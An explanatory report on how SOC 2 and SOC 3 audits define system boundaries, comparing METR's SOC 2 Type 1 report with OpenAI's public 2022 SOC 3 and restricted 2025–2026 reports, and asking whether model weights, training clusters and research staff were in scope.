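# System boundaries in the SOC 2 reports of OpenAI and Anthropic

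## How a SOC 2 report defines the system it examines

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over one of its systems. Controls are policies and procedures, such as a quarterly review of who can log in to a server or a rule that nobody approves their own code changes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports. Companies that sell software or computing as a service buy these examinations largely because their customers want outside evidence that a supplier protects their data.

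OpenAI and Anthropic hold SOC 2 reports for products they sell to businesses. Unlike an ordinary software supplier, both companies also own the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Together with the model's code, the weights are enough to run a copy of it. Both companies also train new models on large computing clusters, and their staff and automated agents use models internally, including models not released to customers. Whether a SOC 2 report covers any of this depends on how the company defined the system that the accountant examined.

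### Who issues the reports and who may read them

Certified public accountants (CPAs) carry out SOC examinations. According to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, they examine a system when the client provides a service to others, and the whole entity when the client is another kind of organisation. A SOC 2 examination covers a system. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans (hosted by the US Department of Labor), lists three parts in a full report of the more demanding type. The first is management's description of the system. The second is management's written assertion that the description meets the profession's criteria and that the controls are effective. The third is the auditor's opinion on both points, with a list of the tests behind it.

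A SOC 2 report is either Type 1 or Type 2. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls, as designed on a single date, would do what the company needs if people followed them. A Type 2 report covers a period of time, adds an opinion on whether the controls worked, and gives each test with its result. A SOC 3 report is shorter: it also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the tests, as the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains.

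| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | one date | a period | a period |
| Opinion on management's description of the system | yes | yes | no |
| Opinion on the design of controls | yes | yes | yes |
| Opinion on whether controls worked | no | yes | yes |
| Tests and results listed | no | yes | no |
| Readers | restricted | restricted | anyone |

The second row follows from the AICPA's glossary, which lists an opinion on whether management presents its system fairly as part of a SOC 2 engagement but not of a SOC 3 engagement. A SOC 3 report therefore gives an opinion on the controls over a system, but not on management's account of the system's boundaries. OpenAI's public report for late 2022 on its API (the interface through which customers' software calls the models) is a short, general-release report of this kind.

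The AICPA's guide for auditors, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*, classes SOC 3 reports as "general-use", while SOC 2 reports are restricted to certain readers. The comparison appended to Blanco and Best's statement lists these as the service company's management, its customers, business partners exposed to risk by their dealings with the system, the accountants who serve those customers and partners, prospective customers and partners, and regulators. All of them must know enough about the system, its suppliers and its risks to understand the report, because the auditor's opinion rests on assumptions about what other parties do. A reader who doesn't know those assumptions will think the opinion gives more assurance than it does.

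An organisation can still choose to publish its report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, has put its whole report on its website, including the auditor's paragraph restricting the report's use. The worked example below uses that report, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), because it is public and comes from the AI field.

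### The boundary and its five components

The AICPA defines a system's boundaries as the "specific aspects of an entity's infrastructure, software, people, procedures, and data" that it needs to perform a function or provide a service. Those five nouns are the components of every system description, and METR gives each a working definition:

- Infrastructure is the physical and virtual equipment: facilities, servers, storage, networks, mobile devices.
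- Software takes in the applications and the operating systems, databases and utilities beneath them.
- People are those who govern, operate, secure or use the system, a supplier's or customer's staff included.
- Procedures are the manual and automated steps by which staff start, authorise, perform and deliver the service.
- Data means the files, databases, transaction streams and outputs that the system uses or processes.

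The key word in the AICPA's definition is "necessary". The boundary depends on the service, so a company with two services can have two systems, each with its own boundary. Where two services share equipment, people or data, the AICPA says that the systems overlap and each keeps its own boundary. For example, if a customer product and a research team use the same storage cluster, the cluster belongs to the product's system to the extent that the product needs it. An examination of the product does not cover the research team's work on the cluster merely because it includes the cluster.

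These definitions come from the March 2020 edition, which is openly readable. The AICPA offers the current texts to anyone who registers for a free account: *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023) for judging controls, and *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria (With Revised Implementation Guidance)* (2025) for judging descriptions. Using the older edition makes little difference. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the 2022 revision left both sets of criteria unchanged and revised only the guidance around them, chiefly the "points of focus", which are illustrations that a company need not meet one by one. METR's 2025 report, prepared under the current edition, supports this where the texts can be compared, since its criterion on physical access matches the 2020 wording exactly. EY's remark does not explicitly cover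 the glossary, which contains the definition of a boundary, but METR's own boundary paragraph repeats that definition almost word for word.

### What management must describe

Management is responsible for the description. Linford & Co, an audit firm, adds a detail that outsiders may not expect: the auditor often drafts the text and the company then reviews it for completeness and accuracy. The auditor goes on to judge whether the same text meets the AICPA's nine description criteria, under which management must set out:

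1. the types of service it provides;
2. its principal service commitments and system requirements;
3. the five components of the system;
4. certain incidents;
5. the trust services criteria that apply, with the controls that answer each one;
6. controls that it assumes its customers operate;
7. suppliers whose controls the service depends on;
8. any criterion that does not apply, and why;
9. in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period.

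A service commitment is a declaration by management to customers about how a system will perform. The AICPA expects to find these declarations in contracts, service level agreements and public statements such as privacy notices. Some apply to every customer, and others come from a single customer's contract. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) gives the examples of securing customer data, keeping the system available around the clock, and classifying data and keeping the confidential part confidential. System requirements specify how the system must work for the company to meet its commitments and obey the law. The 2022 guidance calls for more detail here, and EY notes that referring readers to a description published elsewhere is now often insufficient.

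Management must describe each of the five components in enough detail for a reader to understand how the system functions, including what data goes in, what happens to it and what comes out. It writes for the typical customer. Linford & Co advises describing the aspects of the service that matter to most customers, and not necessarily those specific to a few. The firm also says a description must not omit or distort information that could be key to a reader's decisions. These two pieces of advice can conflict when a reader cares about something most customers never ask about.

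A company does not have to disclose every security incident in its SOC 2 report. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide of October 2022, as quoted in Unified Compliance's *Include a section regarding incidents related to the system*, requires disclosure if either of two conditions is met: the incident resulted from controls that were poorly designed or did not work, or it otherwise led to a significant failure to meet the service commitments and system requirements. Management then gives the incident's nature, timing, extent and disposition. When the rule was new, Plante Moran read it more narrowly. The firm joined the two conditions with "and", and expected disclosure mostly of incidents that the company had to make public anyway, that hurt its operations or reputation, or that led to regulatory filings or sanctions.

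The definition of a system incident also limits what a report discloses. The AICPA's glossary defines it as an event that requires management to act to protect its system objectives, which in a SOC 2 examination are its commitments and requirements. A break-in on a machine outside the system boundary that did not affect the service would probably not count. A report that discloses no incidents is therefore evidence about one service over one period, and only weak evidence about the company.

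When a company depends on a supplier's controls to meet its commitments, the supplier is called a "subservice organisation", and management chooses between two methods of covering it in the report. Under the inclusive method, management's description of the system includes the supplier's controls, and the auditor examines them. Under the carve-out method, the description names only the types of control that the company assumes the supplier has, and the auditor does not examine them. Linford & Co gives the usual example, a cloud host that is assumed to protect its servers from environmental hazards. A company with several suppliers may use both methods.

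A company may also design its controls on the assumption that each customer decides who gets an account and tells the company when to close one. Management has to list these "complementary user entity controls", since the system as a whole fails to meet its commitments if the customer neglects them. Both carve-out and customer controls make the opinion conditional, because the auditor vouches only for the company's part of the arrangement and assumes that the other parties do theirs.

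### From commitments to tests

The auditor judges controls against the trust services criteria, which the AICPA sorts into five categories:

- Security: protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage.
- Availability: information and systems are there for operation and use. The category sets no minimum level of performance.
- Processing integrity: processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
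- Confidentiality: protection of information that the company has designated as confidential, which can include trade secrets and intellectual property.
- Privacy: the handling of personal information, from collection to disposal.

Every SOC 2 report must cover security, while the other four categories are optional, according to Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*. Going by the list in METR's report, the security category has 33 criteria, none of them specific to AI. Seventeen restate general principles of internal control, such as board oversight, clear reporting lines and risk assessment. The other sixteen cover access, operations, changes and risk mitigation.

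Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", whose meaning depends on the type of examination. The AICPA gives the example of criterion CC6.4, which requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information assets to authorised personnel "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, the phrase usually means the company's commitments and system requirements, while in an examination of an entire organisation's cybersecurity, it means the organisation's cybersecurity objectives.

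The examination follows a fixed order. Management names a service, which determines the system boundary. Management then states what it has promised about the service. Those promises and the requirements that follow from them become the objectives. The auditor assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting those objectives, and does not separately assess whether a machine is safe against everything that could happen to it.

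Suppose a company sells access to a model and promises its customers that it encrypts their data and limits who can read it. One server holds both the customers' requests and the model weights. The service cannot run without that server, so the server is inside the boundary. The auditor examines the encryption of customer data, the list of people who can log in, and how quickly the company removes access for staff who leave. But because the company has promised customers nothing about the secrecy of the weights, the auditor does not have to check whether an employee with authorized access could copy them out in small pieces over a month, even though they are stored on a server the auditor examined.

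This argument has limits, because many controls protect everything on a machine, whichever promise they were meant to fulfill. A second login factor that keeps an intruder away from customer data also keeps that intruder away from the weights. A company may also guard a file very well by means that no auditor has examined. The standards also allow a company to go further. The AICPA's definition of system requirements includes "other entity objectives" relevant to the category under examination, so management could write the protection of its own secrets into the requirements. It could also add the confidentiality category and designate the weights as confidential. Management decides whether to do either, and readers can check for these choices in the statement of commitments and requirements, but not in a list of machines.

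### METR's platform as a worked example

METR, which had about thirty staff, received a Type 1 report limited to the security category. The report covers the "Production Inspect Action Platform", which runs automated evaluations of AI models in sealed-off environments, as the platform stood on 1 August 2025. The audit firm Insight Assurance signed the opinion on 16 December 2025.

The boundary is quickest to find in the overview of services, where METR lists what the system includes and excludes in a couple of sentences. The system includes the platform's authenticated API endpoints, the machines that run evaluations, three named data stores, a proxy service called Middleman between the platform and the models, and the web viewer. It also includes the supporting pipelines that build and release code, alerting, and the management of passwords and keys. It excludes "developer sandboxes and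 non-production accounts". A later table of in-scope infrastructure has twelve entries, eleven of them Amazon Web Services (AWS) products.

Under a general rule in a separate paragraph headed "Boundaries of the System", the system includes whatever is necessary for the service and directly supports it, and excludes whatever supports it indirectly. METR does not explain "directly", and the rule is hard to apply because METR's own table of primary software includes Slack for internal messages and Checkr for background checks on new staff, which most people would call indirect support for a platform that tests AI models. The list is a better guide than the rule, which is little help with anything not listed.

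Six security commitments come next, and METR describes them as established internally, which fits a platform that only METR operates. They are:

- access according to a person's role;
- intrusion detection against attackers from outside the boundary;
- vulnerability scans, with penetration tests of the production environment;
- procedures for handling and notifying incidents;
- encryption of customer data;
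- rules for retaining and disposing of data.

The controls closely match these promises. Under the logical access criterion, METR encrypts the data stores "housing sensitive customer data" and divides its network to prevent unauthorised access to customer data.

The effect is clearest in CC6.7, the criterion most relevant to the theft of a large file. It requires a company to restrict the transmission, movement and removal of information to authorised users and processes. METR addresses it with three controls: it encrypts portable devices, manages mobile devices centrally, and uses secure protocols when it sends sensitive data over public networks. None would stop or flag an insider who sends out an unusual volume of data. The auditor still found the design of METR's controls suitable, in all material respects, for METR's commitments. METR had not committed to anything more specific, so this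 is not a criticism of METR or the auditor.

The description is also more specific than the controls about the most sensitive information METR holds. METR's data classification includes material from outside collaborators, such as the performance, identity or existence of unreleased models. METR says it has protected such data with code names, information silos within teams and client-side encryption. The list of controls, which is the part the auditor judged, includes none of these methods. Its closest entry is a general data management policy for confidential data.

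METR carves out AWS and assumes that Amazon handles the physical security of the data centres and the destruction of the physical equipment that hosts the platform. METR therefore lists no control of its own under CC6.4, the criterion on physical access, and assigns the whole criterion to AWS. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report each year, but the auditor's opinion holds only "if the subservice organization applied the complementary controls". METR carves out no other supplier. Auth0, the outside product that handles identity and access for METR, appears only in the software table. METR assumes no customer controls.

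METR states that no significant incident has affected "the services provided to user entities" since the examination date. That would still be true if an incident had affected only a developer sandbox.

### Stated, inferred, unknown

Three labels are useful for sorting claims about a boundary, and METR's report has an example of each.

A claim is *stated* when the company or its auditor puts it in words. That developer sandboxes lie outside METR's boundary is stated.

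A claim is *inferred* when no one states it but other statements make it the likelier reading, and readers must be able to check the reasoning. For example, staff laptops are probably inside METR's boundary, because METR counts desktops and laptops in its system inventory and has controls for managing and encrypting devices. However, the table of in-scope infrastructure omits these computers, and someone who gave that omission more weight could conclude the opposite.

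A claim is *unknown* when the documents support neither answer. METR was moving from an older evaluation service, Vivaria, to the audited platform, and reports that the newer one became its primary internal service only after the examination date. Vivaria's database is on the in-scope list, but METR does not say whether the rest of Vivaria is in scope, and the arguments for and against including it are about equally strong.

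If a company's product page or compliance summary lists its products but doesn't mention its training cluster, the cluster's status is unknown. The auditor notes in METR's report that a system description is written to meet the common needs of a broad range of readers and may leave out aspects that an individual reader considers important. Omissions are even more likely in a product page or compliance summary, which is much shorter than a full SOC 2 report and doesn't have to satisfy description criteria.

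## OpenAI's public report on its API for late 2022

Most of what outsiders know about the boundary of OpenAI's audited system comes from one old SOC 3 report on the company's API. The report covers only the security category, from 1 October to 31 December 2022. Insight Assurance LLC signed it on 19 April 2023. OpenAI's newer SOC 2 reports, for 2025 and 2026, cover longer periods, more products and more categories, but they are available only to customers with accounts, through the company's website for compliance documents, the *Trust Portal*.

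### The copy and the auditor

The details below come from a reposted copy, which is weaker evidence than a file from OpenAI itself. The portal is the natural place for an official copy, but its text doesn't mention a SOC 3 report. It mentions the restricted SOC 2 reports and a publicly viewable certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), an entry in an independent tracker of suppliers' security certificates, does list a SOC 3 report as a public download from the portal, checked on 10 June 2026. The entry gives no period for that report, so it may be newer than the one for 2022. A newer report would be a better guide to the present boundary, but it would not confirm the wording of the old one.

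Insight Assurance describes itself in a company profile on a job board (Jobicy's *Insight Assurance*) as a licensed CPA firm founded by former EY staff, with more than 1,200 client organisations. The licence matters because a SOC examination requires one.

Three months is a short time to observe some controls. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) gives an idea of how often typical controls run. METR reviews its staff's access rights every quarter, and it briefs its board on security and evaluates its employees once a year. An auditor who observed such a schedule for three months would see one access review and perhaps no board briefing. OpenAI's schedule may have been different, but without the list of tests, readers can't tell how many times each control ran in that time.

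The report is narrower still because it covers only the security category. The AICPA requires only the common criteria for an examination of security alone, so Insight Assurance did not apply the additional criteria for confidentiality, the category in which OpenAI could have placed its model weights. The AICPA does include "theft or other unauthorized removal of information" among the things that security controls prevent or detect, but how far those controls had to go depended on what OpenAI had promised its customers.

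### The description, component by component

The AICPA's sample for its members, *Illustrative SOC 3® Report* (2023), has four parts: management's assertion, the auditor's report, a description of the system's boundaries, and the principal service commitments and system requirements. The AICPA adds that this format is only an illustration. OpenAI describes its system in an attachment, which it calls a description of boundaries. As with any SOC 3 report, no auditor has vouched for the completeness of this description.

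For infrastructure, OpenAI names Microsoft's Azure cloud as the host, which does little to separate the API from OpenAI's other work. In January 2023, a few weeks after the audited period, Microsoft (2023) announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's workloads "across research, products and API services". In its own announcement of the extended partnership, OpenAI wrote that the two companies had already built multiple supercomputing systems on Azure, which it used to train all of its models. It also wrote that Azure would "remain" its exclusive cloud provider, which implies that the arrangement was already in place. The API and the training clusters therefore shared a supplier, but they may or may not have shared accounts, networks or storage within it.

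A trained model doesn't fit neatly into the software component, where a reader might look for it. The code that runs the model is software, but the weights are a large file of numbers and so are more like data, and OpenAI's data component is about customer data. OpenAI doesn't mention stored weights under either heading, although the API can't answer a request without them. The omission may be deliberate, or it may have happened because a template made for ordinary software companies has no obvious place for a model.

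OpenAI lists five groups in the people component: executive leadership, Applied AI, IT, security and human resources. It does not list a research group. Applied AI, judging by its name, turns models into products.

OpenAI's list of groups leaves out the researchers who make the models, though it includes executive leadership and human resources, which serve the whole company and have only an indirect role in running the API. OpenAI may have chosen the groups because they operate controls. The four groups other than Applied AI usually do: leadership oversees controls, human resources screens new staff, IT manages devices, and security watches for intruders. If OpenAI chose the groups on that basis, the absence of researchers shows that they ran no controls, but not that they had no access to the API's systems.

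The data component covers customer data, and during the audited months of late 2022 some of that data could pass from the service into work on future models. Gizmodo (2023) reported that data OpenAI had received through the API before 1 March 2023 "may have been used for improvement" unless the customer had opted out. From that date, OpenAI would train on API data only if a customer opted in. The missing research systems therefore matter more, because they were a possible destination for the data that the audited controls protected.

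OpenAI also set a new 30-day limit on how long it kept API data. *OpenAI updates AI model training policies* (2023), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted the limit the day after the change. Both changes came two months after the audited period ended and seven weeks before Insight Assurance signed the report. A customer who read the report in late April 2023 could easily have assumed that the auditor had tested the new limit, which did not exist during the audited period.

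The procedures, the last of the five components, include rules that apply well beyond the team running the API. Some cover "all OpenAI workstations" and others cover all new staff. These rules are the best evidence that the audited controls had some effect on the research side of the company, and the two readings discussed below differ mainly in how they interpret the rules.

### Three commitments to customers

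OpenAI names three service commitments: to give access according to a person's role, to encrypt customer data, and to retain that data under set rules and delete it on request.

OpenAI's list does not include commitments like METR's later ones on intrusion detection, vulnerability scanning with penetration tests, and incident handling. OpenAI may well have done all of these in 2022. The security criteria include a series on system operations, and an auditor would expect controls that detect and deal with security problems whether or not the company had promised them to customers. But the auditor would have judged those controls by OpenAI's promises about access and customer data.

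Two of OpenAI's three commitments are explicitly about customers' data. The third, role-based access, is broader and could also have protected model weights on the same machines. But none of the three commits OpenAI to keeping weights secret, and they don't show how many employees had roles with access to the weights.

OpenAI describes no research systems, so it is also unclear whether its deletion promise covers copies of customer text made for improving models. For example, a customer who had not opted out of sharing might have sent text through the API in November 2022 and asked for deletion in December. If OpenAI had already copied the text to improve its models, it might have deleted that copy too, or only the text in the API's own storage.

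### What Azure and the customers had to do

Insight Assurance's opinion has two conditions, one of which is that Microsoft's controls are assumed to have worked, because OpenAI carved Azure out of the examination.

Because OpenAI rented its machines, it would have had to rely on Azure for the physical security of data centres and the destruction of old hardware, much as METR relied on AWS. A full SOC 2 report lists the company's own controls, so a reader can compare them with the supplier's tasks and see how the work is divided. A SOC 3 report has no such list, so a reader knows that OpenAI depended on Azure but not how heavily.

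Even if OpenAI's training clusters were inside the system boundary, the carve-out would have limited what the auditor examined. OpenAI trained its models on supercomputers that it had built with Microsoft and that ran on Azure, so Microsoft would have been responsible for protecting the buildings and much of the equipment. The auditor would have examined OpenAI's controls, such as who could log in, and accepted Microsoft's physical security without testing it.

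The second condition for OpenAI's commitments to hold is that customers meet their own responsibilities. An API customer typically connects with a secret key, and anyone who obtains the key can send requests in that customer's name. If a developer accidentally publishes the key along with some code, OpenAI's controls will treat a stranger's requests as genuine. Similarly, deletion on request protects only customers who make the request.

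The opinion still has value under both conditions, because a careful customer can check its own controls and ask Microsoft for evidence about Azure. But the opinion does not cover everything between the customer's office and the server that runs the model.

### Two readings of what OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI's account of its system has no research group, no training clusters and no stored weights. It also states no exclusions. For an attachment that OpenAI calls a description of boundaries, this is odd at first sight, because a reader expects a boundary to have an outside. But a company can satisfy the AICPA's definition by listing only what is inside. The same auditor's later report for METR shows how much more a company can choose to tell:

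| | OpenAI, late 2022 | METR, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of report | SOC 3 | SOC 2 Type 1 |
| Opinion on the description | no | yes |
| Commitments named | three | six |
| Research staff named | no | yes, research leads and research staff |
| Exclusions named | none | developer sandboxes, non-production accounts, anything that supports the service only indirectly |
| Cloud host carved out | Azure | AWS |
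| Controls assumed of customers | yes | none |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, since a SOC 3 report is meant to be short. METR could also hardly have left out its researchers, because they are the users of its platform, whereas OpenAI's researchers were not the API's customers. But METR put its sandboxes outside the boundary in one sentence, and even a short report had room for a similar sentence about OpenAI's research.

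One possible reason the report doesn't mention the training clusters is that the audited system was only the API. The data in the report belongs to API customers, the promises are made to them, and the only group that appears to build anything is the one that makes products. The API also doesn't need the training clusters from day to day, since it can keep answering requests for months while no one trains a new model.

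On the other reading, the description is too brief to settle the matter. If OpenAI had rules for all workstations and all new staff, they covered researchers' laptops and newly hired researchers. An auditor testing either rule would normally sample from a company-wide list of machines or recruits, and the sample could have included some from research. Research staff and equipment would then have been part of the examination, even though OpenAI never names them as a group.

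The second reading is right about the brevity, but the company-wide rules prove less than they seem to. Many of the common criteria are about the whole organisation, whatever system is being examined. The AICPA's guidance on them refers to the conduct of management "at all levels" and to the backgrounds of potential and existing personnel, including contractors. A company normally meets such criteria with rules for everyone, as it would be strange to screen only recruits who will work on one product. METR, for example, runs background checks on new employees in general, and this doesn't bring its developer sandboxes inside the boundary. A rule about new staff is therefore to be expected whether or not research systems were in scope.

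The rule about workstations is slightly better evidence, because a workstation is equipment, which is one of the five components. But controlling every laptop also makes sense in an examination of the API alone, because an intruder who takes over any employee's machine may be able to use it to reach the servers that hold customer data. The rule could therefore cover a researcher's laptop without anyone having examined the training cluster it connects to.

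The report states that the API was the audited system. The word "all" leaves little room for exceptions, so we can strongly infer that some of the examined rules applied to researchers and their laptops. It is unknown whether the training clusters were part of the audited system. The first reading gives some reason to think they were outside it, but OpenAI never said so.

The API and the training clusters may also have shared a login service or a store of passwords and keys, in which case the auditor's work on the shared system would have benefited the clusters too. The clusters themselves could still have been outside the boundary, along with any controls OpenAI had on researchers who had legitimately logged in.

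## OpenAI's restricted reports for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's two latest SOC 2 reports are both Type 2. According to notices on OpenAI's compliance portal, the first covers 1 January to 30 June 2025 and the second 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. Together they span eighteen months without a gap.

Both reports cover security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, while the public report for late 2022 covered only security. Of the three additions, confidentiality is the most relevant to models, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it designated its model weights as confidential.

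Neither report covers processing integrity, the fifth category, and OpenAI gives no reason for omitting it. The category suits a payroll service better than a language model, because a payslip is either right or wrong, while a model may process a request as designed and still give a false answer.

The second period is the better test because of its length. In the security measures attached to its services agreement (November 2024 version), OpenAI promises customers a penetration test at least once a year and annual security training for employees, so a twelve-month period should include both.

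### Who may read the reports and who signed them

OpenAI offers the reports on the portal to customers with active accounts. Salesforce also hosts the report for the first half of 2025 on its own compliance website, where the download page, *SOC 2 Report*, lists the confidentiality terms. Readers may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. They may share it with colleagues who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements, but not with third parties unless OpenAI agrees in writing or the law requires it.

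These terms go beyond the accounting profession's own restriction on readers, because OpenAI treats the report as a trade secret. People at many companies can probably read OpenAI's description of its system boundary, but they are not allowed to publish it.

The auditor of OpenAI's SOC 2 reports for 2025 and 2026 is unknown. OpenAI's public notices refer only to an "independent third-party auditor". Insight Assurance signed the report for late 2022, but companies change auditors, so that signature is weak evidence about who audited the later ones.

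The only sign of a newer SOC 3 report is an entry in the independent tracker StackPosture, which may be unreliable. As of 10 June 2026, StackPosture listed no security incidents for OpenAI, although OpenAI had announced the breach at its supplier Mixpanel more than six months before. StackPosture warns that a missing record guarantees nothing. Its SOC 3 entry may still be correct, since StackPosture says it checked the certificates against OpenAI's portal, but OpenAI's notices don't confirm it.

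### The product list of July 2026

For the 2025 report, OpenAI named the products in the notice. For the 2026 report, it refers readers to a separate web page, *Product compliance status* (2026), whose first version is dated 28 July 2026. The page lists the status of eight business products under three frameworks: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, and ISO/IEC 27701 on privacy.

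| Product | Named for the SOC 2 report of January to June 2025 | Frameworks on the list of July 2026 | Named in the portal's ISO 27001 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| API Platform | yes | all three | yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | yes | all three | yes |
| ChatGPT for Education (Edu) | yes | all three | yes |
| ChatGPT Business (earlier Team) | yes | two of three | no |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | no | all three | no |
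| ChatGPT for Teachers | no | all three | no |
| Codex | no | all three | no |
| OpenAI Presence | no | two of three | no |
| Consumer ChatGPT | no | not listed | no |

SOC 2 is almost certainly one of the two frameworks for ChatGPT Business. The 2025 report covered ChatGPT Team, which appears to be the same product under an older name, because OpenAI's April 2025 list of suppliers has "ChatGPT Team" where the July 2026 list has "ChatGPT Business". OpenAI's general security page, *Security & privacy*, also includes Business among the products whose supporting infrastructure an independent auditor has evaluated.

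It is less clear whether the 2026 report covers OpenAI Presence, a platform on which companies run AI agents for customer support and internal requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails* (2026) reported its introduction on 22 July 2026, three weeks after the latest SOC 2 period ended on 30 June. An auditor can test controls only while they are running, so the report could cover Presence only if OpenAI was already operating it before the period ended, perhaps with early customers. Otherwise, SOC 2 coverage would have to wait for the next report.

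A general weakness of this arrangement is that a SOC 2 report covers a fixed period, while OpenAI can at any time change the web page it uses to define what is "currently" in scope. To find out whether the auditor tested a particular product, a customer should check the report's own system description.

Consumer ChatGPT, the version that individuals use, isn't on the list. That may be only because the list's heading covers enterprise products, but OpenAI's security page also describes the SOC 2 examination as covering its "API and ChatGPT business product services". The same page describes OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for AI management, as covering "consumer and business AI products and models". This difference in wording strongly suggests that the SOC 2 reports exclude consumer ChatGPT, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The consumer and business versions may still share servers, and any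 shared servers would be in the audited system as far as the business products need them.

### The Atlas browser, an exclusion in writing

OpenAI has explicitly excluded one product, the Atlas web browser, which had ChatGPT built in. Its help page for business customers, *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, said Atlas was "not currently in scope for OpenAI SOC 2 or ISO attestations" and told customers not to use it with regulated, confidential or production data.

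The exclusion applied to all types of customers. Atlas was off by default for ChatGPT Enterprise but on by default for every ChatGPT Business workspace. An employee of a Business customer could therefore open the unaudited browser with the same account they used for the audited product, even if no administrator had enabled it.

OpenAI also wrote that its security and compliance commitments for ChatGPT Enterprise did not apply to Atlas. If OpenAI had included Atlas in the audited system without extending any commitments to it, the auditor would have had little to judge the browser's controls against. Atlas also produced no logs for OpenAI's compliance interface, and OpenAI warned that its rules on retaining and deleting Enterprise data might not cover browsing data, browser memories and records of agent activity.

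However, Atlas wasn't fully separate from the audited ChatGPT product. One answer on the help page says that customers' single sign-on settings for ChatGPT Enterprise also applied to Atlas, although an earlier line on the same page says there was no sign-on enforcement specific to Atlas. When OpenAI discontinued Atlas, it explained that ChatGPT conversations were separate from Atlas browser data. A single working session could therefore probably leave a conversation in an audited product and a browsing history in an unaudited one.

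OpenAI has retired its Atlas browser, as *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 July 2026 as the planned announcement date and 9 August as the day the browser would stop working. Atlas was still running on 30 June, when the latest SOC 2 period ended, so the exclusion probably applied to at least part of that period.

OpenAI has moved the closed browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex. Codex and several versions of ChatGPT are on the July list with all three frameworks, but it is unknown whether the browser functions are in scope. An auditor may have examined them as part of those products, or they may have been added too late to be examined.

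### Why a tick does not show which machines or staff are in scope

OpenAI says a product is in scope for a framework when "it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework". The list marks these products with a tick, which the key defines as "publicly supported or in scope". A blank means "not in scope or not applicable". None of these phrases refers to any of the five components of a system boundary, which consists of whatever OpenAI needs to deliver the product a customer buys.

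The countries where OpenAI's suppliers process customer data can change while the product name in a SOC 2 report stays the same. In its list of sub-processors (suppliers that handle customer data on its behalf) effective 30 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) named sixteen countries in which Microsoft processed data for the API and the ChatGPT business products. By 9 July 2026, OpenAI had added at least seven more: Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and Spain. The two SOC 2 periods cover most of the time between the lists. Customers could see that the API Platform was in scope in both 2025 and 2026, but not whether the auditor had examined OpenAI's storage in Brazil, for example. The restricted report may well include this, because management has to describe significant changes during a Type 2 period.

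The product list also shows nothing about the staff inside the boundary. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises that only employees whose jobs involve supporting delivery of the services get credentials for the services environment. If OpenAI included that promise in its system description, the auditor would have examined who held those credentials, and the findings would show a good deal about those staff.

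OpenAI's engineers and selected outside integrators lead each deployment of Presence, according to OpenAI's *Presence for enterprise*. OpenAI says in a help article that data handling and service commitments "are defined for each deployment". Since management writes a system description for the typical customer, the auditor may never see a promise that OpenAI makes in a single Presence contract. A tick for Presence also would not show whether the integrators' staff are inside the boundary.

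OpenAI describes scope in more detail elsewhere. It limits its compliance with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, to "the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payment processing". For FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, it lists a version of the API restricted to "supported methods and models" at a designated government endpoint. The public SOC 2 wording has no such qualifier, so an outsider can't tell whether the tick for the API Platform covers every model and function the API offers.

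### The ISO 27001 certificate

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's information security management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its security. The certificate is public, but unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, it doesn't include the results of individual tests.

OpenAI's portal notice limits the certificate to its "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". It also mentions two additional sets of controls for cloud services and an extension for privacy under ISO/IEC 27701. OpenAI describes the scope in terms of services, much as it does for SOC 2, and mentions no data centres, model files or research systems. The general security page uses the slightly broader phrase "management systems supporting" the same three products. The word "supporting" is not enough to conclude that the certificate covers training clusters, though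 a cluster could arguably support a product.

The notice names three products, but at least six have a tick for ISO 27001 in the July 2026 list. The additions are ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and Codex. The notice is probably older than the list, and OpenAI may have extended the certificate since then. OpenAI may also regard the Healthcare and Teachers products as versions of Enterprise and Edu, though that would not explain Codex. The certificate's scope statement should show which products it covers.

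In its list of accreditations, OpenAI also writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" the API and the ChatGPT business products. This is easy to misread, because *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) is a Level 1 self-assessment. A company completes one by answering yes-or-no questions about its own controls, so the listing adds no outside evidence about the boundary.

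### The Mixpanel breach as a test of the incident rule

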